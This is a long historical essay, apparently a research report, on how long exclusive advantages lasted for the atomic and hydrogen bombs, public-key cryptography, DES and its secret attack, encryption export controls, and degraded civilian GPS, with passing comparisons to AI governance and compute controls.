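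Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union about two years at most. Between 1943 and 1945 the Soviet project had too few people and too little uranium to make much use of an early start. Later, its progress depended partly on the supply of plutonium, and Kurchatov's engineers lost a year when they had to shut down their first production reactor. The Soviet Union also produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1951, and a gun-type uranium bomb does not require implosion. Without any spies, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years. The Soviet test would still have come well before mid-1953, so espionage explains only part of the error in the American estimates, and very little of the error in Groves's.

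The rest of the explanation is that the Soviet Union found uranium and put an enormous number of people to work. In August 1945 it did not know where its ore would come from. The Americans had tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. In March 1945 Groves had arranged for 612 bombers to destroy a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because the Soviet army was about to reach it, and American troops later removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the future Soviet zone. But Khariton and a colleague found another 100 tons hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first reactor. If he was right, that one stockpile saved about as much time as the low estimate for all the spying.

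In 1946 prospectors found large uranium deposits in the mountains of Saxony, inside the Soviet zone. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet nuclear programme, about half of them in uranium prospecting and mining. The Manhattan Project had employed about 125,000 at its peak. Groves underestimated how much of Soviet industry Stalin would devote to the bomb, even though the country had just lost some 26 million people in the war. He may well have been right that the industry was weak.

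### How the United States used the four years

During its monopoly, the United States had fewer nuclear weapons than outsiders might have supposed. Declassified American counts put the stockpile at 9 bombs in 1946 and 170 in 1949. Holloway cites a later study by the main Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that the United States would not have won a war against the Soviet Union even with the roughly 1,000 bombs it had in 1953.

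The bomb gave the United States little diplomatic leverage. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped it would put pressure on Moscow. Stalin expected this pressure and resolved to look unafraid. He did not think war was close, and he told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. Holloway thinks this determination to look tough contributed to crises such as the Berlin blockade.

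In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations. The plan would have created an international body to control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the plan's failure, including growing Cold War hostility, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

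A better offer might not have succeeded. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate at the time, wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Holloway began his research sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr, who had wanted to approach Stalin before the bomb was used, but came to doubt that Stalin would ever have seen the weapon as a shared danger. He still thinks that telling Stalin openly about the bomb in July 1945 would have damaged relations less than Truman's vague remark about a powerful new weapon. The American and Soviet governments did not discuss what the bomb meant for them between Hiroshima and the opening of the UN talks.

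Meanwhile the United States let its atomic intelligence decline. During the war Groves had run a unit that correctly judged the German bomb project to be far behind. According to Houghton, the government broke up much of this organisation after the war and rebuilt it slowly because officials believed they had years to spare. Poor intelligence then produced reassuring estimates, so officials saw no urgency in improving the intelligence. The government reacted strongly only after the monopoly ended. In April 1950 the policy paper NSC 68 called for a huge increase in military spending, the kind of reaction Soviet leaders had hoped to avoid by keeping their project secret.

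### The hydrogen bomb

The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted either nine months or three years. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms, which a fission bomb sets off. In the two-stage design, the fission bomb compresses a separate store of fusion fuel, and designers can make the explosion almost as large as they like. The United States tested this design in November 1952, producing an explosion equal to about ten million tons of TNT.

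In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested the "layer cake", a single-stage bomb with alternating layers of fission and fusion fuel, which yielded about 400,000 tons. The speed of Soviet progress shocked American officials, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But most of the layer cake's energy came from fission, and the design could not be scaled up indefinitely. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb, which yielded 1.6 million tons, in November 1955. The American lead was therefore three years for two-stage bombs and nine months for any bomb that used fusion.

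Spies seem to have contributed less to the hydrogen bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept, and the Soviet leadership gave it to one of two design groups. Andrei Sakharov, in the other group, devised the layer cake design. Just before the 1955 test, the Soviet scientists told their leaders that they did not know whether the Americans had found the two-stage principle, but guessed from the size of American explosions that they had. Holloway takes this as evidence that the Soviet scientists worked out the principle themselves.

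The Americans gave the Soviets a reason to try to build a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists recommended a hydrogen bomb programme in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing. Truman announced the American programme on 31 January 1950, and Stalin signed the orders for a Soviet one before the end of February.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

| State | First bomb | Years after the United States |
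|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 |
| France | 1960 | 15 |
| China | 1964 | 19 |
| Israel | 1967, with no announced test | 22 |
| India | 1974 | 29 |
| Pakistan | 1998, first test | 53 |
| North Korea | 2006, first test | 61 |

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His defence secretary had listed eight countries likely to acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had the bomb by then. India and South Africa built it later, and the other four never did. Writing in Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at a philanthropic adviser, blames the forecasters' assumption that the barriers were technological rather than political. Forecasters in the 1940s had underestimated what a determined state could do. By 1960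 Denis Healey, a future British defence minister, was writing that no country able to make the bomb had yet resisted doing so, and forecasters in that decade assumed that every capable state would be determined to build it.

Fissile material is still the main technical obstacle. The basic physics has been public for decades, but a state cannot build a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment became easier after the war, when small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States perfected the centrifuge, which Ord rates as about 50 times more efficient than other ways of separating uranium. This has not produced many more nuclear-armed states, which suggests that technical difficulty alone did not keep their number small. About two dozen countries now keep some of the necessary skills and facilities as a hedge but have not built a weapon.

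Robichaud therefore puts most weight on choice, arguing that the great majority of states weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. Alliances reduced the benefits. The United States promised to protect allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own allies. Treaties and penalties raised the costs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb agreed not to acquire it and to let international inspectors check their nuclear plants.

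The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, and France and China stayed out of it. After India's test in 1974, the countries that exported nuclear equipment agreed on stricter rules for selling it. The United Nations later imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

The political measures depend on the material being hard to produce, though. Enrichment plants and reactors are large and slow to build, which gives inspectors something to examine and other governments time to react. (Robichaud suggests that computing power is the most likely equivalent of this material for AI.) But a basic inspection agreement covers only what a government declares. In the 1990s, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and that North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. Robichaud thinks that a careful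 and patient cheat would probably succeed.

A few states have also given up nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs in 1989, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine surrendered the Soviet weapons on their soil in exchange for economic and security assistance.

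## Strong cryptography, 1970 to 2000

An encryption method is mathematics, so anyone who understands it can use it. Unlike a nuclear weapon, it requires no fissile material that a government could control. To keep a method to itself, a government has to hide the idea or restrict what people do with it, and between 1970 and 2000 governments tried both. British intelligence kept a new way of encrypting messages secret, but outsiders published it within seven years. IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, kept a way of attacking ciphers secret for about sixteen years. The United States also restricted exports of encryption whose mathematics had already been published, then lifted most of those restrictions in 2000.

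Until about the 1970s, governments were almost the only users of encryption. According to a 2021 lecture from the Blavatnik School of Government, this was partly because of the computing power encryption required and partly because both sides needed identical keys.

### Public-key encryption

In a conventional cipher, the sender and receiver use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so somebody has to deliver the key beforehand. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) pointed out that this would suit computer networks badly. A network of n users has (n² − n)/2 pairs who might want to talk privately, each with its own key, so 1,000 users would need 499,500 keys.

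The British armed forces already had this problem in the 1960s. James Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, thought it obvious that secret communication required a secret shared in advance. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker for any eavesdropper. The receiver, knowing exactly what the noise was, could then subtract it. The two speakers needed no shared secret because the receiver took part in the encryption.

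Ellis wondered in bed one night whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he proved that they could in principle. His January 1970 report described the process using look-up tables that were far too large to build. He left the practical version to others because he thought he was weak in number theory.

Nobody at GCHQ found a practical version of Ellis's idea for almost four years, and some of his colleagues thought it was crazy. In 1973 a mentor described the problem to Clifford Cocks, who had joined less than six weeks earlier, just after leaving a doctorate in number theory. In *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, an interview for the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, Cocks says he worked out the basis of a solution at home that evening. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) explains the method in a few hundred words.

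Cocks's method was essentially the one now called RSA, after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who found it again at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is hard. ThatsMaths' *A Toy Example of RSA Encryption* (2016) shows how it works with very small numbers:

1. The receiver chooses two primes, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get n = 55. She publishes 55 together with an encrypting power, e = 7.
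2. She calculates (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, then looks for a number d such that 7 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. The answer is d = 23, because 7 × 23 = 161 = 4 × 40 + 1. She keeps 23 secret.
3. The sender wants to send H, the eighth letter of the alphabet. He calculates 8⁷ = 2,097,152, divides by 55, and sends the remainder, 2.
4. The receiver calculates 2²³ = 8,388,608 and divides by 55. The remainder is 8, so the letter is H.

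An eavesdropper knows 55, 7 and 2. The obvious way to find 23 is to split 55 into 5 and 11 and repeat the receiver's calculation. That is easy with 55, but Rivest, Shamir and Adleman recommended primes of 100 digits each in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. A fast computer of the time could encrypt a message with a 200-digit n in a few seconds. Cocks had estimated that an interceptor's work would grow roughly with the fourth root of n, or about 10⁵⁰ steps for a 200-digit n. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to factorise, and a 200-digit n is no longer secure.

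Cocks's version differed from RSA mainly in using n itself as the encrypting power, a difference that Ellis calls superficial.

GCHQ soon had a second method. Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, proposed that the sender and the receiver should each scramble the message with a secret number of their own and then each remove their own scrambling. Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks, later simplified this. The two sides agree openly on a number x. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other picks b and sends xᵇ. Both can then calculate xᵃᵇ and use it as a key, while an eavesdropper who has only xᵃ and xᵇ cannot feasibly do so. (All the arithmetic uses remainders, as in RSA.)

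Williamson wrote down this simpler version on 10 August 1976. On 3 June, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, had sent a journal their paper containing the same key exchange. Ellis writes that Williamson thought of it long before he recorded it, which is plausible, but according to the dated documents GCHQ had no lead.

GCHQ's mathematicians were also unsure of their discovery. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove that his method was secure, though he added that nobody could prove it for ordinary ciphers either. He estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to exchange keys once. GCHQ told its intelligence allies about the discovery and seriously considered using it. Ellis had been trying to save money on delivering keys, but GCHQ concluded that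 using the discovery would cost too much.

### Rediscovery and disclosure

Diffie and Hellman presented the public-key idea at a conference in June 1976 and published a fuller article in November. They still had no complete public-key cipher and described the problem as "still largely open". Rivest and his colleagues, who say this article prompted their research, had RSA by 4 April 1977, five months after it appeared. GCHQ had taken almost four years to get from the idea to a working method. Cocks, one of its mathematicians, solved the problem in an evening, but nobody had put it to him before then. Publication exposed the problem to many more people who might solve it.

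GCHQ was therefore about six and a half years ahead with the idea and a little over three years ahead with the cipher. But its exclusive period was zero if counted from first working use, because it had built nothing before outsiders published. According to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, the first military device to use public-key encryption was the STU-III, an American secure telephone from the mid-1980s.

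GCHQ kept its secret for twenty years after outsiders had published the same methods. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him little more than "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*. In a history that GCHQ did not publish in his lifetime, Ellis wrote that most scientists gain by publishing, but cryptographers gain by telling possible adversaries as little as they can, and reveal old secrets only when keeping them brings no further benefit. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* gives 1997 as the year of official disclosure. The occasion was only a public talk that Cocks was about to give on a new idea in public-key cryptography, and the agency expected people to ask whether he had worked on the early versions. In *Front doors and strong locks* in 2016, Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, released Ellis's original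 papers after 46 years and conceded that the agency had not been "instinctively keen" to share with universities.

The dates of the secret work come from GCHQ, which stood to gain credit from them. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Diffie nevertheless accepted the claim of parallel invention. Ellis's account is more believable because he conceded that GCHQ had not anticipated the knapsack scheme, another early public-key method. The NSA has sometimes said that it had public-key cryptography even earlier, but Schneier found no confirmation.

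### A secret attack on ciphers

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, record the message that authorised a payment and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM designed a cipher with technical advice from the NSA, and in 1977 the US government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read DES messages.

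Don Coppersmith, who had been on IBM's design team, finally explained the design of DES in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). By 1974, the team knew of a powerful attack that nobody had published. After talks with the NSA, IBM said nothing about it, because explaining the design would have revealed the attack and weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

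The attack is called differential cryptanalysis. DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round it combines half of the data with part of the key using exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It then passes the result through eight small look-up tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four.

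An attacker who follows one message through DES soon gets lost, because the unknown key affects every step. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts two messages, a and b, and follows the difference between them. If both meet the same key k, the key cancels out:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to an S-box differ without knowing either input. The output difference is less predictable, but some differences occur much more often than others. If the inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, the outputs differ by 0010 a quarter of the time, compared with a sixteenth if all sixteen output differences were equally likely. The attacker links likely differences across many rounds and encrypts an enormous number of message pairs. A pair that comes out with the predicted final difference has probably followed the predicted path, which reveals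 part of the key.

IBM chose the S-boxes to make such paths rare. One rule was that no input difference could produce any particular output difference more than a quarter of the time. Other rules forced small differences to spread, so that on average at least 1.6 S-boxes per round would receive differing inputs. The attacker can skip some rounds at either end but still has to predict about twelve, which involve about 19 S-boxes. By this rough calculation, a predicted path succeeds at most once in 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) attempts.

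Outsiders developed differential cryptanalysis in steps. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a Japanese cipher called FEAL by comparing related messages. In 1989 Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, showed an attack on a shortened version of DES but did not explain it. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) then described the general method, which broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer.

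*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) describes an attack that breaks all sixteen rounds of the cipher with less work than trying every key. But the attack needs about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by a machine that holds the key, which Coppersmith reasonably called infeasible.

Coppersmith had an obvious interest in defending his own design, but Biham and Shamir's experiments support his account. DES with random S-boxes was very easy to break. Reordering the original S-boxes could cut the number of messages needed for the attack by a factor of about 500, and changing a single entry could weaken the cipher. The eight-round version of FEAL, a cipher whose designers presumably did not know of the attack, could be broken with 128 chosen messages. A team that did not know of differential cryptanalysis would have been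 very unlikely to choose the S-boxes used in DES.

DES may have helped to keep differential cryptanalysis secret, because IBM had built it to resist the attack. It was the best-known public cipher, and academic cryptographers spent years studying it. Biham and Shamir say that another cipher, FEAL, prompted the first version of their method. Even before that, the secrecy was not perfect, because outsiders had worked out several of IBM's design rules by studying DES's published tables.

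Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about sixteen years from 1974, and longer if the NSA had it before IBM did. IBM's team had its own name for the method, the "T attack", which suggests that the team did not simply learn of it from the NSA. It is not publicly known whether Soviet codebreakers also had it. IBM stayed silent for about eighteen years, until Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir, shortly before their book went to press, that his team had known of the method. When they asked whether it was the strongest attack on DES the team had known about, he refused to say.

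Outsiders criticised the short key from the start, and good S-boxes did not fix that weakness. A 56-bit key has about 72,000 trillion possible values. In the 1970s Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips could try them all in about a day. A declassified NSA history says that the agency pressed IBM for a key of only 48 bits, and that they compromised on 56. The NSA seems to have wanted a cipher that had no shortcuts for rivals to discover, but whose key was short enough for a very rich organisation to find by trying every value.

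### Restricting what was already public

Once RSA was published, the US government could restrict only the products that used it. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it, though Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country. Officials argued that unrestricted exports would give adversaries secure communications. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts this argument in its search for precedents for the export controls that Washington placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

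From 1992 the government quickly approved exports of mass-market software that used certain ciphers with keys of 40 bits or less. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so DES, with 56-bit keys, has 65,536 times as many as a 40-bit cipher.

Export controls did little to stop people who gave software away. In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted each message with a fast conventional cipher and used RSA to send the key. Others posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. Levy reported in *Crypto Rebels* (1993) on the cypherpunks, a growing movement of programmers who wanted everyone to have strong encryption. US Customs investigated Zimmermann for about three years for exporting munitions but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published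 PGP's source code as a book. The controls did not cover printed books, so a foreign reader with a scanner could lawfully rebuild the program.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which was meant to encrypt telephone calls strongly while still letting police decrypt them. The chip used an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. The cipher was secret, so independent experts could not inspect it. Two government agencies would each hold half of a key to every chip, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that American officials could unlock.

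In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way round the government's access. Each call began with a block of data that identified the chip to investigators, and only a 16-bit checksum guarded it against forgery. A user could therefore try random blocks until the receiving chip accepted one, which took about 65,000 tries on average, and then use the strong encryption without the government being able to unlock it. Few people bought Clipper telephones anyway, and by 1996 the plan had failed. The idea of holding users' keys survived for a while in Britain. *The GCHQ Protocol and its Problems* describes a proposal there to license companies as "trusted third parties" only if they stored their customers' keys to the government's satisfaction.

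Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the US Constitution, and two of three appeal judges agreed in May 1999. The appeal court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The case added to the pressure for reform but produced no lasting appeal ruling.

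In November 1996 President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys.

Even DES's 56-bit keys soon looked weak. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with the DES Cracker, a machine that had cost less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate, testing every possible 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds.

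In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell encryption with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a one-time review, though exports to embargoed countries remained banned. Programmers could post open source code online if they notified the government.

### Whether the controls achieved anything

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the controls failed because knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software, and industry pressure eventually forced the government to give way. They are right if the aim was to keep strong encryption from determined foreigners, since a foreign government or a careful criminal could have obtained PGP from 1991 onward.

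The controls look more successful if the aim was to keep ordinary traffic readable. An agency that collects communications in bulk cares most about software's default settings, since few people change them. Netscape, the leading browser company of the mid-1990s, produced one version of its browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher used borrowed computer time to break a message encrypted by the 40-bit version in eight days, and an intelligence agency could certainly have done the same. For most of the decade in which the web became a mass medium, its users outside the United States had weak encryption or none.

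It is hard to say how much of that delay the controls caused. Encryption slowed down the computers of the time, RSA was under patent in the United States until September 2000, and PGP was notoriously hard to use. Most e-mail remained unencrypted for years after the rules changed, so export law cannot have been the only obstacle. The strongest evidence that the controls had an effect comes from browsers, where the company had already written the strong version but the law stopped it from shipping that version abroad.

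The controls also left weak encryption in software that people kept using. Web servers continued to accept "export-grade" connections so that older browsers could reach them. Many, including the one for the NSA's website, still did in March 2015, when researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone positioned between a browser and a server could alter the opening messages so that the server supplied a 512-bit RSA key of the old export type. Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted the key although they had not asked for it. Factorising a number of that size, about 155 digits, took a few hours and roughly $100 of rented computing.

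Logjam, announced two months later, did the same to Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. It exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself. Because many servers used the same 512-bit prime number, an attacker could do about a week of calculation once and then break individual connections in a minute or two. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Academic researchers discovered both attacks, and there is no public evidence that criminals had used them widely, so the measurable harm was mostly the cost of repairs. But the people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whose encryption the export rules had never been meant to weaken.

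### Why the durations differ

| Advantage | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption, at GCHQ | Ellis's report, January 1970 | Independent rediscovery, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| The cipher now called RSA, at GCHQ | Cocks's note, November 1973 | Independent rediscovery, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis, at IBM and the NSA | 1974 or earlier | Independent rediscovery and publication, 1990 | About 16 years or more |
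| Export controls on RSA products | RSA in public, April 1977 | Workaround: PGP reaches foreign users, 1991 | 14 years |
| Export controls on RSA products | RSA in public, April 1977 | Public availability abroad, January 2000 | Almost 23 years |

The size of the outside research community explains less about how long rediscovery took than one might expect. Cocks recalls that very few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, and van Oorschot, in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, credits the public discovery to Diffie, Hellman and "a few souls" around them. This small group found the public-key idea in about six years, while a larger community in the 1980s took longer to find differential cryptanalysis.

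Whether outsiders had a reason to look probably mattered more. Civilians looked for a new way to deliver keys because computer networks had given them the same problem the British armed forces had faced. Academics had no similar reason to suspect an unknown attack on ciphers, and they were unlikely to find one by studying DES.

The two secrets also differed in how much their holders could do with them. Public-key encryption became valuable only once engineers built it into equipment, which GCHQ could not afford to do. An agency that knows an attack such as differential cryptanalysis can use it alone and immediately on other people's messages without their noticing, much as it can use a secret software flaw. The public record does not show how much the NSA gained from differential cryptanalysis in those sixteen years. It may have gained a great deal, or very little if its targets used ciphers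 that resisted it.

Export controls formally lasted longest because they did not depend on secrecy. Foreign mathematicians could read the RSA article in a library, and the law did not stop them from writing their own programs. The controls mainly restrained American companies that had foreign sales to lose. Zimmermann gave PGP away, so his foreign users had strong encryption in 1991, while most of Netscape's foreign users had to wait until 2000.

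## GPS and the degraded civilian signal, 1990 to 2000

The US government owned every GPS satellite, which gave it more control over GPS than it had over published ciphers. From 1990 to 2000 it used that control to deliberately give civilians a less accurate signal than its own forces had. By about 1995 civilian engineers, some of them working for other parts of the government, had found a way around most of the restriction. The government still encrypts a separate military signal.

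GPS was meant to serve civilians as well as the military from the start, so it was never exclusive in the way the atomic bomb was. Weeden (2025) found that the 1973 memo setting up the programme included an instruction to consider civilian needs, and that the Pentagon announced a policy of civilian access in 1981. This contradicts the common account, repeated by McGee (1999) in *Global Positioning System Selective Availability*, that President Reagan opened a military system to civilians in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. The armed forces kept only the better accuracy to themselves, leaving civilians with a less accurate service.

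### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts a coded radio signal that includes the time and the satellite's position. A receiver generates its own copy of the code and delays it until it matches the received signal. The delay is the signal's travel time, and multiplying it by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite.

If all the clocks were perfect, three distances would be enough to fix a position in three dimensions. But the clock in a receiver is wrong by some unknown amount b, which adds the same error to every distance. The measured distance to a satellite at (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is therefore

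ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + cb.

The receiver has four unknowns to find (x, y, z and b), so it needs four satellites.

The calculation works only if the satellites broadcast the correct time and position. Selective Availability, the Pentagon's name for the restriction, could falsify both. It made the clock signals run slightly fast or slow by constantly changing amounts. Measurements in 1990 found these clock errors but no sign of false position data. The errors followed a secret pattern that authorised receivers could subtract, but they changed too slowly for other receivers to average them away quickly.

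The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) estimated how much each source of error contributed:

| Typical error in one measured distance, in metres | Civilian service | Military service |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 0 |
| Ionosphere | 7.0 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary clock and orbit errors | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Receiver noise | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.8 |
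| Lower atmosphere | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Combined | 25.3 | 4.1 |
| Resulting horizontal accuracy | 101.2 | 16.4 |

The combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. To get the horizontal accuracy, the Council multiplied it by 2 for the typical arrangement of the satellites, and by 2 again so that about 95 per cent of positions would fall within the result. Without the 24 metres from Selective Availability, the same calculation gives about 33 metres for civilians. Selective Availability therefore caused most, but not all, of the gap between the two services. Much of the rest came from the ionosphere, which delays radio waves by an amount that depends on their frequency. Military receivers could calculate the delay because they used two frequencies, while civilian receivers used only one.

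A clock error of 80 billionths of a second is enough to put a distance wrong by 24 metres.

### Switched on, off and on again

The government switched on Selective Availability for its second-generation satellites on 25 March 1990. Surveyors had been buying GPS equipment since the mid-1980s, so the restriction took away accuracy that people were already using.

The civilian signal had been degraded for less than five months when the government set the errors to zero for the Gulf crisis. The official *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points* dates this to September 1990, but laboratories that used GPS to compare atomic clocks saw the errors disappear on 10 August, eight days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The August date is more reliable because it comes from measurements of the signal.

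American troops were short of military receivers in the Gulf War. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) reports that the army had only 550 of its portable sets when the war began. *GPS History, Chronology, and Budgets*, an appendix to a 1995 study by the research institute RAND, reports that the Pentagon bought 10,000 receivers from one commercial maker and 3,000 from another, and that nearly 90 per cent of the receivers used in the war were commercial. Some soldiers asked their parents to post them one. The degradation was off throughout the fighting, although Porteous and Kaplan write as if it still affected the commercial sets. Had it been on, those sets would have given American troops less accurate positions in a desert with few landmarks.

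The government restored the errors on 1 July 1991.

### Differential GPS

Selective Availability caused almost the same error in receivers near one another, a weakness that no change to its secret pattern could fix. Differential GPS operators use this by placing a receiver at a precisely surveyed point, so they know its true distance to each satellite.

Suppose a satellite is 21,000,000 metres from the reference station, but the station's receiver measures 21,000,030. The station broadcasts a correction of minus 30 metres for that satellite. A ship 50 kilometres away measures a distance to the same satellite that is 31 metres too long. Applying the correction reduces the error to 1 metre. The ship corrects its distance to every satellite in view and then works out its position as usual.

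A false clock signal shifts the measured distance by the same amount for every receiver, so the correction removes the error completely if it arrives in time. A false orbit affects receivers in different places differently, but only slightly, because the satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up. If a satellite's broadcast position were wrong by 100 metres, the resulting distance errors at two receivers 100 kilometres apart would differ by at most about half a metre.

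Differential GPS also removes most of the errors caused by the atmosphere. The RAND study gives an accuracy of 1 to 5 metres for users within 100 to 200 kilometres of a station, so a civilian using the method could get a more accurate position than a soldier relying on the military service alone. Surveyors who also measured the radio wave itself, which is about 20 centimetres long, got positions accurate to within a few centimetres.

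Selective Availability made corrections more expensive to supply, because stations had to update them often as the errors changed. The National Research Council calculated that without it, a station could wait 22 minutes between clock corrections before the natural drift of the satellite's clock added 20 centimetres of error.

The US Department of Transportation was soon funding systems to remove the errors that the Department of Defense was deliberately adding to the civilian signal. The Coast Guard, then part of the Transportation Department, was building a free differential service for harbours and coasts, due to open in 1996. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration, another part of the department, awarded a $475 million contract for the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS). Under the plan, 24 ground stations would measure the errors across the country, two master stations would compute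 corrections, and geostationary satellites would broadcast them to aircraft. The Pentagon regarded WAAS as a threat to national security. WAAS did not open for general aviation use until 2003, after the deliberate errors had ended, but it still corrected natural errors and warned pilots of faulty signals.

Differential GPS, the workaround for Selective Availability, is older than the restriction itself. McGee dates the first system to 1995, but the RAND study cites a 1986 survey of differential methods. The year 1995 better marks when the workaround had undone most of the restriction. By then, five years after the government first switched on Selective Availability, commercial correction services were available worldwide, and the National Research Council concluded that they had "significantly undermined" it.

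Pentagon officials disagreed, telling the Council that an enemy was much more likely to use the plain civilian signal, which took less effort and skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy local correction stations. The Council replied that any enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also set up a correction station and make it hard to find. It added that a weapon accurate to 100 metres could already do great damage.

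The Council made the stronger argument about what an enemy could do, but it did not show that any enemy was doing it. According to the RAND study, a cruise missile flying at 100 metres can pick up a ground transmitter's signal only within about 40 kilometres, unless the station uses lower frequencies or a satellite relay. The restriction had become an expense for shipping companies and surveyors, but it may still have hindered a poorly equipped army.

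### Why the Pentagon agreed to stop

The Council recommended jamming as a replacement for Selective Availability, which made the signal worse everywhere on Earth to hinder an enemy in one place and still left that enemy with 100-metre accuracy. A jammer could deny the enemy all use of the civilian signal, including differential corrections to it, without affecting users in the rest of the world. The Council thought the armed forces could learn to rely on jamming in less than three years, and wanted the deliberate errors set to zero at once.

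Congress also applied pressure with a clause in the *Defense Authorization Conference Report* that barred the Pentagon from using Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless it submitted a plan that included ways of denying GPS to hostile forces. In March 1996 President Clinton pledged to stop degrading the civilian signal by 2006, with yearly reviews starting in 2000.

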